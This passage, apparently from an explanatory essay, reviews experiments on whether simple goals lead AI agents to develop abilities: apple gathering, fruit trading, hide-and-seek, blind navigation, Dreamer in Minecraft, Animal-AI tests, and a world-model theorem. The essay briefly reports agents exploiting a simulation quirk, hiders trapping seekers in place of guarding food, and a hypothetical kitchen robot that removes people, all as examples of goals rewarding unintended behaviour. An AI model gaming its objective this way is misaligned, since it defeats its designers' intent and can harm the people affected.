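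Removing a rival gains an agent more apples only when apples are scarce. Suppose one agent can pick at most 20 apples in 100 steps. If only 10 apples grow in that time, two peaceful agents get 5 each, while an agent on its own gets all 10. Removing the rival for 100 steps therefore gains 5 apples, minus any the agent missed while aiming. If 40 apples grow, each agent already picks 20 with its rival present, so an attack gains nothing. Similarly, in the experiment, no agent learned to attack when apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them.

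Attacking a rival resembles building the pebble collector's cart, because aiming takes time now and the extra apples come later. Where apples were scarcer, agents that gave more weight to future reward attacked more.

Agents with larger networks were also more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues explain that aggression took more ability in this game, because an agent could gather peacefully while attending only to apples but had to line up with a moving target to hit a rival.

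The researchers then paired aggressive and peaceful agents in every combination. Where the agents' individual and joint interests conflicted, the result was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent got more apples by attacking, whatever the other did, but both got more if neither attacked than if both did. Two agents that each learn to pursue their own reward can therefore end up with fewer apples than two that never learned to aim at each other.

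In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, and each gets more if both are within that distance. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the reward distance was longer. Some found each other first and then went after the prey, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

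Larger networks had the opposite effect here, making the wolves more cooperative. Hunting together is more complicated than hunting alone because a wolf has to take its partner's position into account. In both games, extra capacity helped agents learn the more complicated strategy, which was hostile in the apple game and cooperative in the wolf game.

These agents affect each other and adjust to each other as they learn, but that doesn't mean they reason about each other. Each one treated the other as part of the environment, and Leibo and colleagues write that the agents "do no recursive reasoning about one another's learning". An agent could learn to fire whenever a red square is directly in front of it without representing that the red square wants apples.

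The same question arose when scrub jays moved food that another bird had watched them hide. To answer it, an experimenter needs two situations that look alike but differ in what the rival has seen. The Gathering agents would fail such a test because their networks chose each action from the current view alone, with no memory of what a rival had seen.

### Apples for bananas

Trade is a more elaborate social behaviour than firing a beam because both sides must take part. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether agents would learn to trade in Fruit Market, a game with five apple farmers and five banana farmers.

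An apple farmer on a ripe apple tree picks two apples at once. On a ripe banana tree, it has only a 5 per cent chance per step of picking two bananas. But it gets a reward of 8 for eating a banana and only 1 for eating an apple. For banana farmers, the fruits are reversed. Each step a player takes reduces its reward by 0.25, and a player that has gone 30 steps without eating loses 1 per step until it eats.

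Players can advertise any of 18 offers, such as three apples for two bananas, to others within four tiles. When two players in range have compatible offers, the game swaps their fruit automatically. The researchers trained 16 separate agents from scratch, for an average of 800 million steps each.

The agents learned to trade at prices that reflected supply. When apple and banana trees were equally common, they moved through several exchange rates and settled on three apples for three bananas. When apple trees were twice as common, they settled on three apples for two bananas. The rewards did not force these prices, because every available price was better for an apple farmer than eating its own crop. Even giving three apples for one banana earned it 8 instead of 3. But the game did favour competition, because it paired players with the most generous compatible offer first.

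Some agents became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive. On one map, two of the four banana farmers in the same role resold some of the apples they had bought. They earned 1,289 and 1,185 per episode, while the two that resold none earned 941 and 927.

The agents' behaviour did not always match textbook economics. Johanson and colleagues raised the reward that banana farmers got for apples and expected them to outbid each other, but neither the price nor the number of apples produced went up. The researchers call their results on supply and demand a partial success.

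### What the designers had to supply

Without the automatic swap, when the agents had only general actions such as dropping an item or giving it to another player, they did not learn to trade. An agent that hands over an apple gains nothing unless the other agent has already learned to hand something back. The pebble collector had the same difficulty with its cart, but here two learners have to find the right sequence at the same time. The designers solved the problem for the agents by building in the swap, which Johanson and colleagues compare to the conventions and property rights that make human trade possible.

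The penalty for hunger mattered just as much, although trained agents almost never went hungry. Without it, virtually no trade developed. Johanson and colleagues suggest two reasons. Agents that have learned that eating brings reward tend to eat every fruit immediately, which leaves them nothing to trade. And without the penalty, apple farmers spent much of their time slowly picking bananas, which nobody else needed from them. The penalty gave agents a reason to pick the easy crop and carry some spare fruit, and with spare fruit they could discover trade by chance.

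To separate the two reasons, the researchers removed the penalty again but prevented farmers from harvesting the other crop. Trade developed, but later than it did with hunger, so both explanations seem partly right.

The learning method mattered too. When Johanson and colleagues repeated the experiment with an older algorithm, only eight of the 16 agents ever scored better than −970 per episode, the score of an agent that never moves or eats. The goal, the fruit and the available actions were the same, so the difference came from the algorithm.

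Johanson and colleagues accept that abilities may emerge as *Reward is enough* proposes, but point out that this would take an enormous amount of exploration. In Fruit Market, agents needed a lot of help to find just one new skill, even with hundreds of millions of steps to practise.

### Hide-and-seek

Other agents can also provide some of that help by giving a learner a series of smaller problems. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, found this in a simulated game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI.

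One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Each hider gets 1 point per step while all the hiders are out of sight and loses 1 while a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite. The seekers can't move for the first 40 per cent of the game, and nobody scores then. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, but the only other thing that affects their score is a penalty for straying too far from the arena.

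At first the seekers simply chased the hiders, who ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. Within another 10 million games, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building anything.

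Baker and colleagues expected this to be the end. But after about 380 million games in all, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and ride it to the shelter. This worked because a quirk in the simulation lets an agent push itself along while standing on a box it is holding. The hiders responded by locking the boxes as well.

The reward stayed the same, but what agents had to do to earn it changed. A simple shelter protected hiders from seekers that could only run and stopped working once the seekers could use ramps. Researchers call this an autocurriculum, a series of lessons that learners create for each other. It makes exploration easier because each new strategy is a fairly small change from the last. An agent acting at random would almost never lock every ramp and box and then build a fort, but a hider that already builds forts only has to add one more precaution.

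This also gives the social brain hypothesis a possible mechanism. Once a monkey has learned to find a tree's fruit, a rival monkey can learn to get there first, whereas the tree doesn't learn to hide its fruit.

Baker and colleagues did not expect the series to go beyond six stages in this arena. When they removed the walls and started every game with the same objects in the same places, only two stages appeared. During training, they also used a second network to estimate future reward, and it received information about the whole arena, including what was hidden from the agents. Without that extra information, agents trained with the same amount of computation never progressed beyond using ramps.

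This mechanism also requires competition. Johanson and colleagues note that when agents share all their interests, a partner that responds well to an agent's present behaviour gives that agent less reason to try anything new.

### Guarding food in the arena

In one version of the game with food, Baker and colleagues scattered 50 pellets across the middle of a walled room. The seekers gained 3 points for each pellet they collected, and the hiders lost 3. The hiders pushed the seekers, who could not yet move, into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

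This guards food effectively, and it took teamwork. But it resembles Glukhov's kitchen robot, which kept the kitchen clean by removing the people who made the mess. A goal can reward social behaviour without rewarding the kind its designer intended.

In another version, hiders could eat food while they were out of sight, and each new pellet appeared at a random spot in a central square. When the sides of the square were a fifth as long as those of the arena, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square. When they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. With the same goal and available actions, a modest change in the size of the square determined whether the hiders learned to protect the food.

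### Do the skills carry over?

Baker and colleagues tested whether hide-and-seek had taught the agents anything general by giving them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that started from scratch and agents that had trained on a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
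| Track how many of six boxes have gone out of sight on each side | Slightly worse than the agents trained to explore |
| Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both groups |
| Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both groups |
| Put boxes on marked spots | Slightly better than both groups |
| Build a shelter around a post | Same final score as agents starting from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

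Surprisingly, after hundreds of millions of games that rewarded good shelters, the agents were no quicker to learn to build one for a new purpose. On the building tasks, agents from the first stage of training, before any had used tools, did about as well as those from later stages.

Competition produced a series of specialised abilities that transferred only a little to other tasks. In a memory test where agents had to lock a box and return to the start, those from the last stage did 20 per cent better than those from the first. But the agents were very good at tracking hidden boxes in the first stage and lost that ability later. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were so entangled with the original game that further training could not easily reuse them.

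### Playing with strangers

Social skills might also fail to carry over from familiar partners to new ones. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 21 games. In one, apples stop growing back if the players pick a patch bare. Agents trained in a fixed group for a billion steps per game. They then played the same games in about 85 test scenarios, most with unfamiliar players, without learning any further.

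Many agents that scored well in training did badly in the tests. This happened, for example, in a version of the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating brings the highest reward if both players do it but leaves a player worse off if its partner does not. Agents trained on the group's average reward instead of their own did about as well in training as the selfish agents, but with unfamiliar partners their scores fell closer to those of an agent acting at random. They had met only cooperators in training, so they had never learned to deal with a player that took advantage of them.

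Selfish training was not always better. In a game called Clean Up, berries stop growing unless somebody takes time off from picking to clean a river. Only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random play. In two cooking games, where players had to follow recipes together, none of the agents beat random play, even with the partners they had trained with.

Leibo and colleagues also tested groups made up entirely of copies of one agent. In a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, one type of agent did well in its usual group but badly among copies of itself. Some of those agents had learned one job and relied on others to do the rest. Dividing up the work is an efficient way to cooperate, but it left individual agents with narrower abilities than the group's score suggested.

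One result supports the idea that agents learn well from opponents. In two competitive games, agents trained directly against the unfamiliar players in a test did worse than agents that had played only within their own group. The direct training should have been an advantage, but Leibo and colleagues explain that the test players were too strong to learn from. Agents that start out together improve at about the same pace, so each had an opponent it could almost beat, as the hiders and seekers did.

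All of these tests changed which other players an agent met but kept the game the same. Coping with unfamiliar players would have shown that an agent could generalise within one task, but not that it could take up a new goal.

### Gatherers that have read about sharing

Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including writing about bargaining, theft and overfishing. A model in charge of a gatherer might therefore suggest a fair quota before anyone has picked an apple, while the Gathering agents needed millions of steps of practice to learn to use a beam. The goal of gathering apples would then elicit a social ability that the model had already learned from human text.

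In a related thought experiment, Johanson and colleagues imagine connecting a hundred capable agents to a language model so that they can talk to each other in a realistic simulated world. They doubt that company and conversation would be enough to set off runaway invention, because the agents would also need something in their world that made inventing worthwhile. A scarce food supply might provide that incentive, but it would still be unclear how much of the resulting behaviour came from the scarcity and how much from the language model.

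An orchard where trees bear more fruit the more often agents pick them could help to separate the two, as long as nobody tells the agents about this rule. Agents that rely on familiar lessons about shared resources will hold back and collect fewer apples than they could. If they notice the pattern and start picking freely, they have learned something from the orchard.

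## Simulated navigators, miners and food finders

When agents compete for the same apples, their rivalry creates some of the pressure to learn. An agent acting alone has only its goal, its physical surroundings and whatever its designers built in. Researchers have tested how capable such agents can become by having them cross houses without sight, dig for diamonds in the video game Minecraft and look for food among obstacles.

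### Crossing a house without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to walk through 3D copies of real houses to a given point, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of where they started. The agents could step forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and they had 2,000 steps to stop within 20 centimetres of the target. Their only sensor gave their position and heading relative to the start, so they could detect a wall only by trying to step forward and failing to move.

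Each agent was a general-purpose recurrent neural network, which keeps a set of numbers as its memory and updates them at each step. The design did not reserve any of these numbers for a map. The agents trained for about 2 billion steps in 483 houses, and the researchers then tested them in 18 houses that the agents had never entered.

The agents reached the target on 95.1 per cent of trips, about as often as an agent with a depth camera, but their routes were less direct. Wijmans and colleagues measured efficiency by dividing the length of the shortest route by the length of the route taken, counting failed trips as zero. The blind agents scored 62.9 per cent, so they walked roughly 16 metres for every 10 metres of the shortest route. The agent with the camera scored 83 per cent.

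The blind agents spent most of each trip close to a wall, even though they were rewarded for taking short routes. Wijmans and colleagues explain that a blind agent in an unfamiliar house can locate obstacles only by bumping into them. The agents had no collision sensor, but they learned to detect collisions without one. A simple classifier could determine from an agent's memory, with 98 per cent accuracy, whether the agent's last move had hit something. Ten of the 3,072 numbers in the memory were enough for 96 per cent accuracy.

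When the researchers cut an agent's memory to the latest step, the agent almost never reached the target. Performance improved as they lengthened the memory, up to about 1,000 steps, in which an agent walks 89 metres on average. These agents had trained with a full memory and then lost part of it, so the result may overstate how much memory the task needs. Agents trained with a short memory from the start did better. But even with 256 steps, the longest memory the researchers could train agents with, they did not match an agent with unlimited memory.

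### Moving a memory into another agent

To find out whether an agent's long memory contained more than a list of past moves, Wijmans and colleagues adapted a 1973 experiment by Emil Menzel, in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's steps. In the new version, one agent walked to its target. The researchers then copied its final memory into a second agent and had that agent make the same trip from the original starting point.

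The second agent's efficiency was 85 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first. Part of that gap has nothing to do with memory, because the researchers had to leave out the 5 per cent of trips that the first agent failed. A fairer comparison is with an agent that had the same training but received an empty memory. Efficiency was 13 percentage points higher with the copied memory than with the empty one.

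The improvement came partly from skipping detours. The researchers labelled 216 of the first agents' trips by hand and found that 62 per cent included at least one loop, where the agent went out of its way and came back. Second agents cut out many of these loops and crossed parts of the floor where the first agent had never been. They benefited just as much when they had to walk from the target back to the start, which they could not have done by repeating a list of moves.

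Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory, covering only places within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by dividing the area where it agreed with the real one by the total area covered by either. The average was 32.5 per cent, so the maps were rough. When an agent had walked beside one wall, the network often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Some of that detail must have come from what the drawing network had learned about houses in general.

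The experiment rules out several simpler explanations. The agents could not sense landmarks or smells, and they could not have memorised the test houses in training. A recurrent network might store a useful record of any walk, even if it had not learned to navigate. To check this, the researchers moved an untrained network along the trained agents' paths and copied its memory into second agents. This memory helped them no more than an empty one, and floor plans drawn from untrained memories scored only 12.5 per cent. The useful memory therefore came from learning to reach targets.

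The agents remembered where the walls were, though nobody had rewarded them for it. This is better evidence than anything in the animal studies that a simple goal can produce an ability without rewarding it directly, because the animals' abilities might have evolved for some other reason.

### Does reaching a point require a map?

A goal can produce an ability without requiring it. The researchers compared their agents with a version of the Bug algorithm, a simple insect-inspired program that heads straight for the target, follows any wall in its way until it is past, and then heads for the target again. Given a hint at each wall about whether to go left or right, this program reached the target every time, but with an efficiency of only 46 per cent. Reaching the target therefore doesn't require a map of the house, though remembering the layout helps when the route needs to be short.

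Better senses may also remove the need for a map. Wijmans and colleagues tried to draw floor plans from the memories of agents with depth cameras. The trained agent's memory did slightly worse than an untrained agent's on the overlap score (40.1 against 42.9 per cent), but better on a measure that gave equal weight to walls and open floor (61.8 against 53.1 per cent). The researchers suspect that agents develop strategies like map-building only when the problem has no easier solution. An agent that can see a doorway, for example, has less need to remember it. If the researchers are right, giving an agent richer information about its world can lead it to develop fewer abilities.

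The variety of houses mattered too. In another experiment, agents trained in a single house, using coordinates that stayed fixed to the house instead of resetting on each trip. They learned almost perfect routes without taking up wall-following, but they failed every time in a new house. Although the goal and the network were the same as before, the agents could now earn the reward by memorising one house.

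The training reward also depended on how each step changed the remaining distance along the shortest walkable route, which the simulator could calculate from the floor plan. If an agent had to walk away from the target to get around a wall, it was rewarded immediately for doing so. The agents received no reward during the tests, so they could not have used it to find their way. But the experiment doesn't show whether rewarding arrival alone would have produced the same memory. The agents also got error-free readings of their position, which desert ants have to estimate from the sky and their own steps.

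### Twelve milestones to a diamond

Mining a diamond in Minecraft takes a longer chain of actions. Players break and place blocks in a large world that the game generates afresh each time. To reach a diamond, a player first has to make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a stone pickaxe, and use that to mine iron for an iron one. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe the third version of the Dreamer algorithm, which they believe was the first to collect diamonds from scratch, without human examples or a planned series of lessons.

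Dreamer consists of three neural networks that learn together:

- The world model compresses what the agent sees into a short code. From that code and a possible action, it learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the game will continue. It also has to reconstruct the original image, which keeps it from leaving too much out of the code.
- The critic estimates how much reward will eventually follow from a situation.
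- The actor chooses actions.

The agent plays the game and records what happens, and the world model learns from these records. The actor then trains inside the world model. Starting from a recorded situation, it chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and this continues for 16 steps. The critic estimates what would follow after that. When a sequence is better than the critic's estimate, the actor becomes more likely to choose those actions again.

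At Minecraft's 20 steps per second, an imagined sequence covers less than a second of play, so Dreamer never maps out a route to a diamond. While playing, it takes whatever action its actor outputs, without looking ahead. If it gathers extra wood that it will need a minute later, it does so because its critic has learned that having plenty of wood tends to lead to more reward.

All ten Minecraft training runs found diamonds at least once within 100 million steps, the equivalent of nearly 2,800 full-length games. But *TransDreamerV3* (2025), which describes a modified version of the algorithm, reports that the original solves the diamond task only occasionally.

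### What the designers gave Dreamer

Dreamer earned 1 point for its first diamond in each game, and 1 point each for its first log, plank, stick, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, iron ore, furnace, iron ingot and iron pickaxe. It also gained or lost a hundredth of a point when its health changed. One of its inputs showed which items it had already obtained. Dreamer had to learn how to get each item, but its designers had chosen which items to reward.

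This helped because Dreamer discounts future reward by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward one minute away counts for only about 2.7 per cent of its value. At the human pace of 20 minutes, a diamond would count for less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth of a point at the start of the game. Even if Dreamer could find one in five minutes, it would count for only about 15 billionths of a point. If only diamonds had been rewarded, this agent would have had almost no reason to pick up its first log.

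The designers also simplified the controls by giving the agent ready-made actions for crafting items and letting blocks break within a few steps. In the ordinary game, breaking a block means holding down a mouse button for hundreds of steps. Hafner and colleagues calculate that an agent choosing at random among 25 actions would do this for 400 steps in a row about once in 10^560 attempts. If three steps are enough, a random agent succeeds once in 15,625 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. Hafner and colleagues argue that learning to hold down a button isn't what makes Minecraft interesting. That is reasonable for a test of learning algorithms, but the change removed an obstacle that an agent pursuing the goal would otherwise have had to overcome, as the automatic swap did for the fruit traders.

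This help was not enough by itself. Three other learning algorithms had the same milestones and simplified controls, and none found a diamond, though several got as far as advanced items such as the iron pickaxe. Since all four had the same goal and world, Dreamer's advantage came from how it learns. The comparison does not show how much of that advantage came from the world model, because the algorithms differ in other ways too. Dreamer's designers chose to have it predict the results of its actions and practise on those predictions. It did not develop this method by pursuing diamonds, although the pursuit gave it something to predict.

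Much of what Dreamer learned did not come directly from reward either. In separate tests on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped its internal representation from learning by predicting reward or by reconstructing images. Its performance depended mostly on reconstructing images. This fits Byrnes's point that brains train much of their sensory processing on prediction. Reward still mattered, because it influenced where the agent went and therefore what it saw.

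Dreamer has also done well on more than 150 other tasks, including Atari games and controlling simulated robots, without any change to its settings. But each task had its own newly trained agent, so an agent that has learned to mine diamonds cannot play Atari games. Hafner and colleagues suggest that future research could train one world model across many domains.

Dreamer 4, the next version, learns from recordings of people playing Minecraft. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how a sequence of prompts guides it through intermediate tasks towards getting a diamond. It makes a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of games and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, but gets a diamond in only 0.7 per cent. Long chains of actions evidently remained hard even with human examples. Because some of its skill came from the people in the recordings, Dreamer 4 is weaker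 evidence than its predecessor about what a goal can produce.

### Food in an arena

The navigators and the miner faced new houses and landscapes, but always the same kind of problem. In the Animal-AI Environment, the kind of problem changes while the goal stays the same. An agent in a simulated arena collects coloured spheres that stand for food. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) describes the original design, in which the agent can push objects by moving into them but cannot hold them. In a competition that year, developers could train their programs with all the walls, ramps, boxes and other items that would appear in the tests, but they did not see the tests themselves, which the organisers adapted from experiments on animals.

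*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 of these programs with 52 children aged six to ten, who played the same tasks as an online game. Most of the programs had learned by reinforcement learning. The researchers had excluded programs that failed at least two of the four simplest food tasks, so all 30 could find food in the open. On average, the children earned 61 per cent of the available points across 40 tasks, and the programs earned 34 per cent.

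The table's last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen program outscored a randomly chosen child, counting a tie as half a win. If the two groups were equally good, the chance would be 50 per cent.

| Level | What the agent has to do | Chance that the program scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get food in an open arena | 35% |
| 2 | Choose the better of several visible options | 43% |
| 3 | Get around or over fixed obstacles | 3% |
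| 4 | Avoid dangerous areas | 17% |
| 5 | Work out where food must be from where it is not | 13% |
| 6 | Do earlier tasks with changed colours or shapes | 10% |
| 7 | Keep going when the lights go out | 19% |
| 8 | Keep track of food that has moved out of sight | 5% |
| 9 | Choose between different amounts of food | 14% |
| 10 | Use objects to get at food | 25% |

The two groups did not differ significantly on the first two levels, but the programs fell far behind when something stood between them and the food. Even the two best programs, Trrrrr and ironbar, kept pushing forward against a transparent barrier with food visible behind it. Moving towards visible food works in an open arena, so training there doesn't require an agent to learn anything else.

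The programs also did badly at finding hidden food. When food dropped into a hole, Trrrrr circled on a large ramp instead of searching for it. The two best programs did worse than the average child at choosing among several hiding places.

### Changing the colours or the starting point

Some tests changed details that should not matter. The programs did much worse on a simple food-finding task when the walls, floor and ceiling had unfamiliar colours. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that the programs were taking shortcuts, such as relying on familiar colours, that happened to work in training.

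Trrrrr's results on two mazes with Y-shaped fences support the same conclusion. In the first maze, the food lay inside the Y and the agent started outside, facing the Y's point. In the second, the agent started inside and the food lay at the point. Trrrrr passed the first test and failed the second, although the fence was the same.

Voudouris and colleagues also report that the 30 programs as a group did significantly worse on the second maze than on a similar maze made of blocks (p = 0.031), but not on the first (p = 0.054). This difference adds little to the much stronger evidence from the colours, because the two p-values are close together and merely fall on opposite sides of the conventional 0.05 cut-off.

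Success on a single test could be just as misleading. In one task, an agent could earn more by waiting for two extra pieces of food before taking the piece that ended the game. Ironbar did this and Trrrrr did not, but the results were reversed in a version where the lights went out from time to time. Voudouris and colleagues doubt that either program had a general ability to wait for a larger reward, though someone who had run only one of the tests might have concluded that one did.

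These failures resemble those of the navigators that trained in a single house. They suggest that finding food in training taught the programs little that transferred, even to other ways of finding food. But the developers did not disclose how they trained their programs, so it is unclear how varied the training was. Training with more kinds of obstacles might have worked better, as training in many houses did for the blind agents.

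### Where the children's advantage came from

The children had spent at least six years among real doors, boxes and balls before they saw the arena, so the task mostly elicited abilities they already had. Their scores did not clearly depend on age, but the results of children who often played joystick games tended to follow a different pattern from those of the others. All the children also had twice as much time for each task as the programs and could learn from one task to the next. The comparison therefore shows which abilities the programs lacked, but not that the goal of finding food could never have produced them.

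The programs also had some advantages. Trrrrr and ironbar beat the average child on two tasks in which the lights went out, but they received their speed and direction as exact numbers, while the children had to read them from a display. Developers had also added rewards and hand-written rules to some programs. Trrrrr, for example, got extra reward for moving upwards, which led it to seek out ramps. It still did worse than ironbar on the ramp tasks in level 3, so even rewarding an ability directly did not reliably produce it.

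On the hardest tasks, part of the difficulty came from the simulation. Most children failed to pull food out of a danger zone with a hook-shaped block, although human infants can solve a real string-pulling problem at about 42 weeks. The agent has no hands, and the hook is so large that a player cannot see all of it at once. At least six children solved every task, so the tasks were possible. Still, a low score is weak evidence that a program does not understand tools.

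Researchers have also used the arena to test language models that can process images. Any success may come from what these models had already learned from human text and pictures, as with a language model that controls a gatherer.

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) described the latest version of the arena in *The Animal-AI Environment* and wrote that it could still support experiments too difficult for state-of-the-art systems. They added a foraging task in which a tree drops ten pieces of food, and the agent has to collect them all before its health runs out. As an example of near-optimal performance, they wrote a program that heads for any food it detects and, when stuck, moves forward while turning left or right at random. The program has no map or plan and doesn't need to learn. An agent trained on this task could become an excellent forager without acquiring any of the abilities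 the other tests measure.

Another of their tasks is slightly harder. The agent has to press a button and then collect the food that appears. An untrained agent might rarely touch the button, so Voudouris and colleagues designed a series of five lessons. In the first, the agent starts directly in front of the button, where it is likely to press it by accident. It starts further away in later lessons, and anywhere in the arena in the last. Like Dreamer's milestones, the lessons help the agent reach the final goal while keeping that goal simple. Training the same agent with and without the lessons can show how much its success depends on them.

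## A theorem on which goals force an agent to model its world

Experiments show how particular agents work. The blind navigators learned to remember where walls were, while the hand-written food finder did very well without a map. Only a proof can establish that every agent that reaches a certain level of success must know how its world works.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a wide enough set of multi-step goals must contain a model that predicts what its actions will lead to, and that an outsider can work out this model from the agent's choices alone. The result goes against Rodney Brooks's 1991 view that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without representing anything, because the world is its own best model.

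### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states and that the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions, and each action in a given state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other eventually, so no mistake is permanent. A squirrel's world breaks this last assumption, because a squirrel that starves cannot return to an earlier state.

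A goal is a set of desired states or actions together with a time, which can be now, the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives, and the depth of a combined goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. Which it should attempt depends on how likely each is to work.

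The agent is a rule that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns an action. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is called the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean a set of estimates of the world's probabilities, accurate to within some error. Other researchers use the term differently. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the term's meanings, and notes that one can even view a rule for choosing actions as containing a model.

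### Betting on a door

Suppose a robot lives near a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes and then swings shut. We want to know whether the robot's behaviour reflects that 70 per cent, but we can't look inside the robot or watch the door. Instead, we give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- step left, then push the door 100 times and have it open at most k times
- step right, then push the door 100 times and have it open more than k times

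After the first step, the robot only has to keep returning to the door and pushing, so its chance of success depends on which way it steps first.

| k | Chance that the door opens at most k times | Chance that it opens more than k times |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 98% |
| 65 | 16% | 84% |
| 69 | 45% | 55% |
| 70 | 54% | 46% |
| 75 | 89% | 11% |
| 80 | 99% | 1% |

We repeat the offer for each value of k. A perfect robot steps right for every k up to 69 and left from 70 onwards. We can infer from that switch that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time, without seeing it open.

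A much worse robot's choices reveal nearly as much. If δ is 0.5, the robot needs only half the best possible chance of success. But stepping left at k = 60 would give it a 2 per cent chance when 98 per cent was available, so it still has to step right. It can choose the worse side only when k is 68, 69, 70 or 71, so its first step to the left must come when k is between 68 and 72.

To recover the whole model, we would repeat this for every combination of a state, an action and a next state. A world with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 such combinations.

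### How accurate the model must be

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered probability satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here P is the true probability, P with a hat is the estimate, n is the greatest depth of goal the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate. A goal with 100 pushes has a depth of 201, because the first step is one subgoal and each push adds two, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the outcome. For the sticky door, the formula gives these maximum errors:

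| Pushes | Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 20,001 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.014 |

The maximum error falls as the agent becomes more competent and as its goals get longer. Even an agent that reaches only a tenth of the best possible chance must reflect the door's behaviour accurately if it can reach that level on long enough goals. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster than the formula implies, roughly as δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n.

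Rare events are an exception. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, a perfect agent with 100-push goals could still be wrong about that probability by about 0.003, three times its true value. Richens and colleagues conclude that limited agents need to model only the more common events.

They also tested the method on agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers used simpler bets, such as whether the door will open ten times in a row or stay shut k times in a row. If the door opens 70 per cent of the time, a perfect agent bets on staying shut when k is 2 and on ten openings when k is 3. These two choices alone show that the probability is between about 0.70 and 0.76.

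With goals of depth 10, the average error was 0.171 for the agents with the least experience and 0.066 for those with the most. At depth 100, the errors were 0.156 and 0.032, and increasing the depth to 600 hardly reduced them further. But the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that one can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it does not show that an agent built without a model will develop one.

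### Containing a model and using it

The paper first appeared as *General agents need world models*. The newer title, with "contain", is closer to what the proof establishes. A robot carrying a printed list of the right first step for every k would contain the 70 per cent in the theorem's sense, although it never calculated a probability or planned anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

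They also point out that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to work out good behaviour for any well-defined goal in the same world. A set of simple tasks could therefore lead to general ability, but the robot with the printed list would still need some way to extract the probabilities and plan with them. General intelligence also includes coping with unfamiliar circumstances, and Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a changed world takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent may have to know which features of its world cause which others, and this cannot always be worked out from the probabilities in the theorem.

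### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem guarantees nothing useful about agents whose goals have a depth of one, meaning agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues therefore proved a second result about these agents.

Suppose the robot has one attempt to open the door and can either push or pull. If pushing works 70 per cent of the time and pulling 20 per cent, it should push. It should also push if the chances are 7 per cent and 2 per cent. Its choice shows which action is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work.

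Richens and colleagues show that this holds however many one-step goals we offer. In a world where every action has the same effects, all choices are equally good, so the same pattern of choices is perfect whether the door opens always, never or half the time. No method can therefore narrow down even one probability from the behaviour of a perfect one-step agent. An agent needs a world model only when its goals extend over several steps.

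### Worlds the agent cannot fully see

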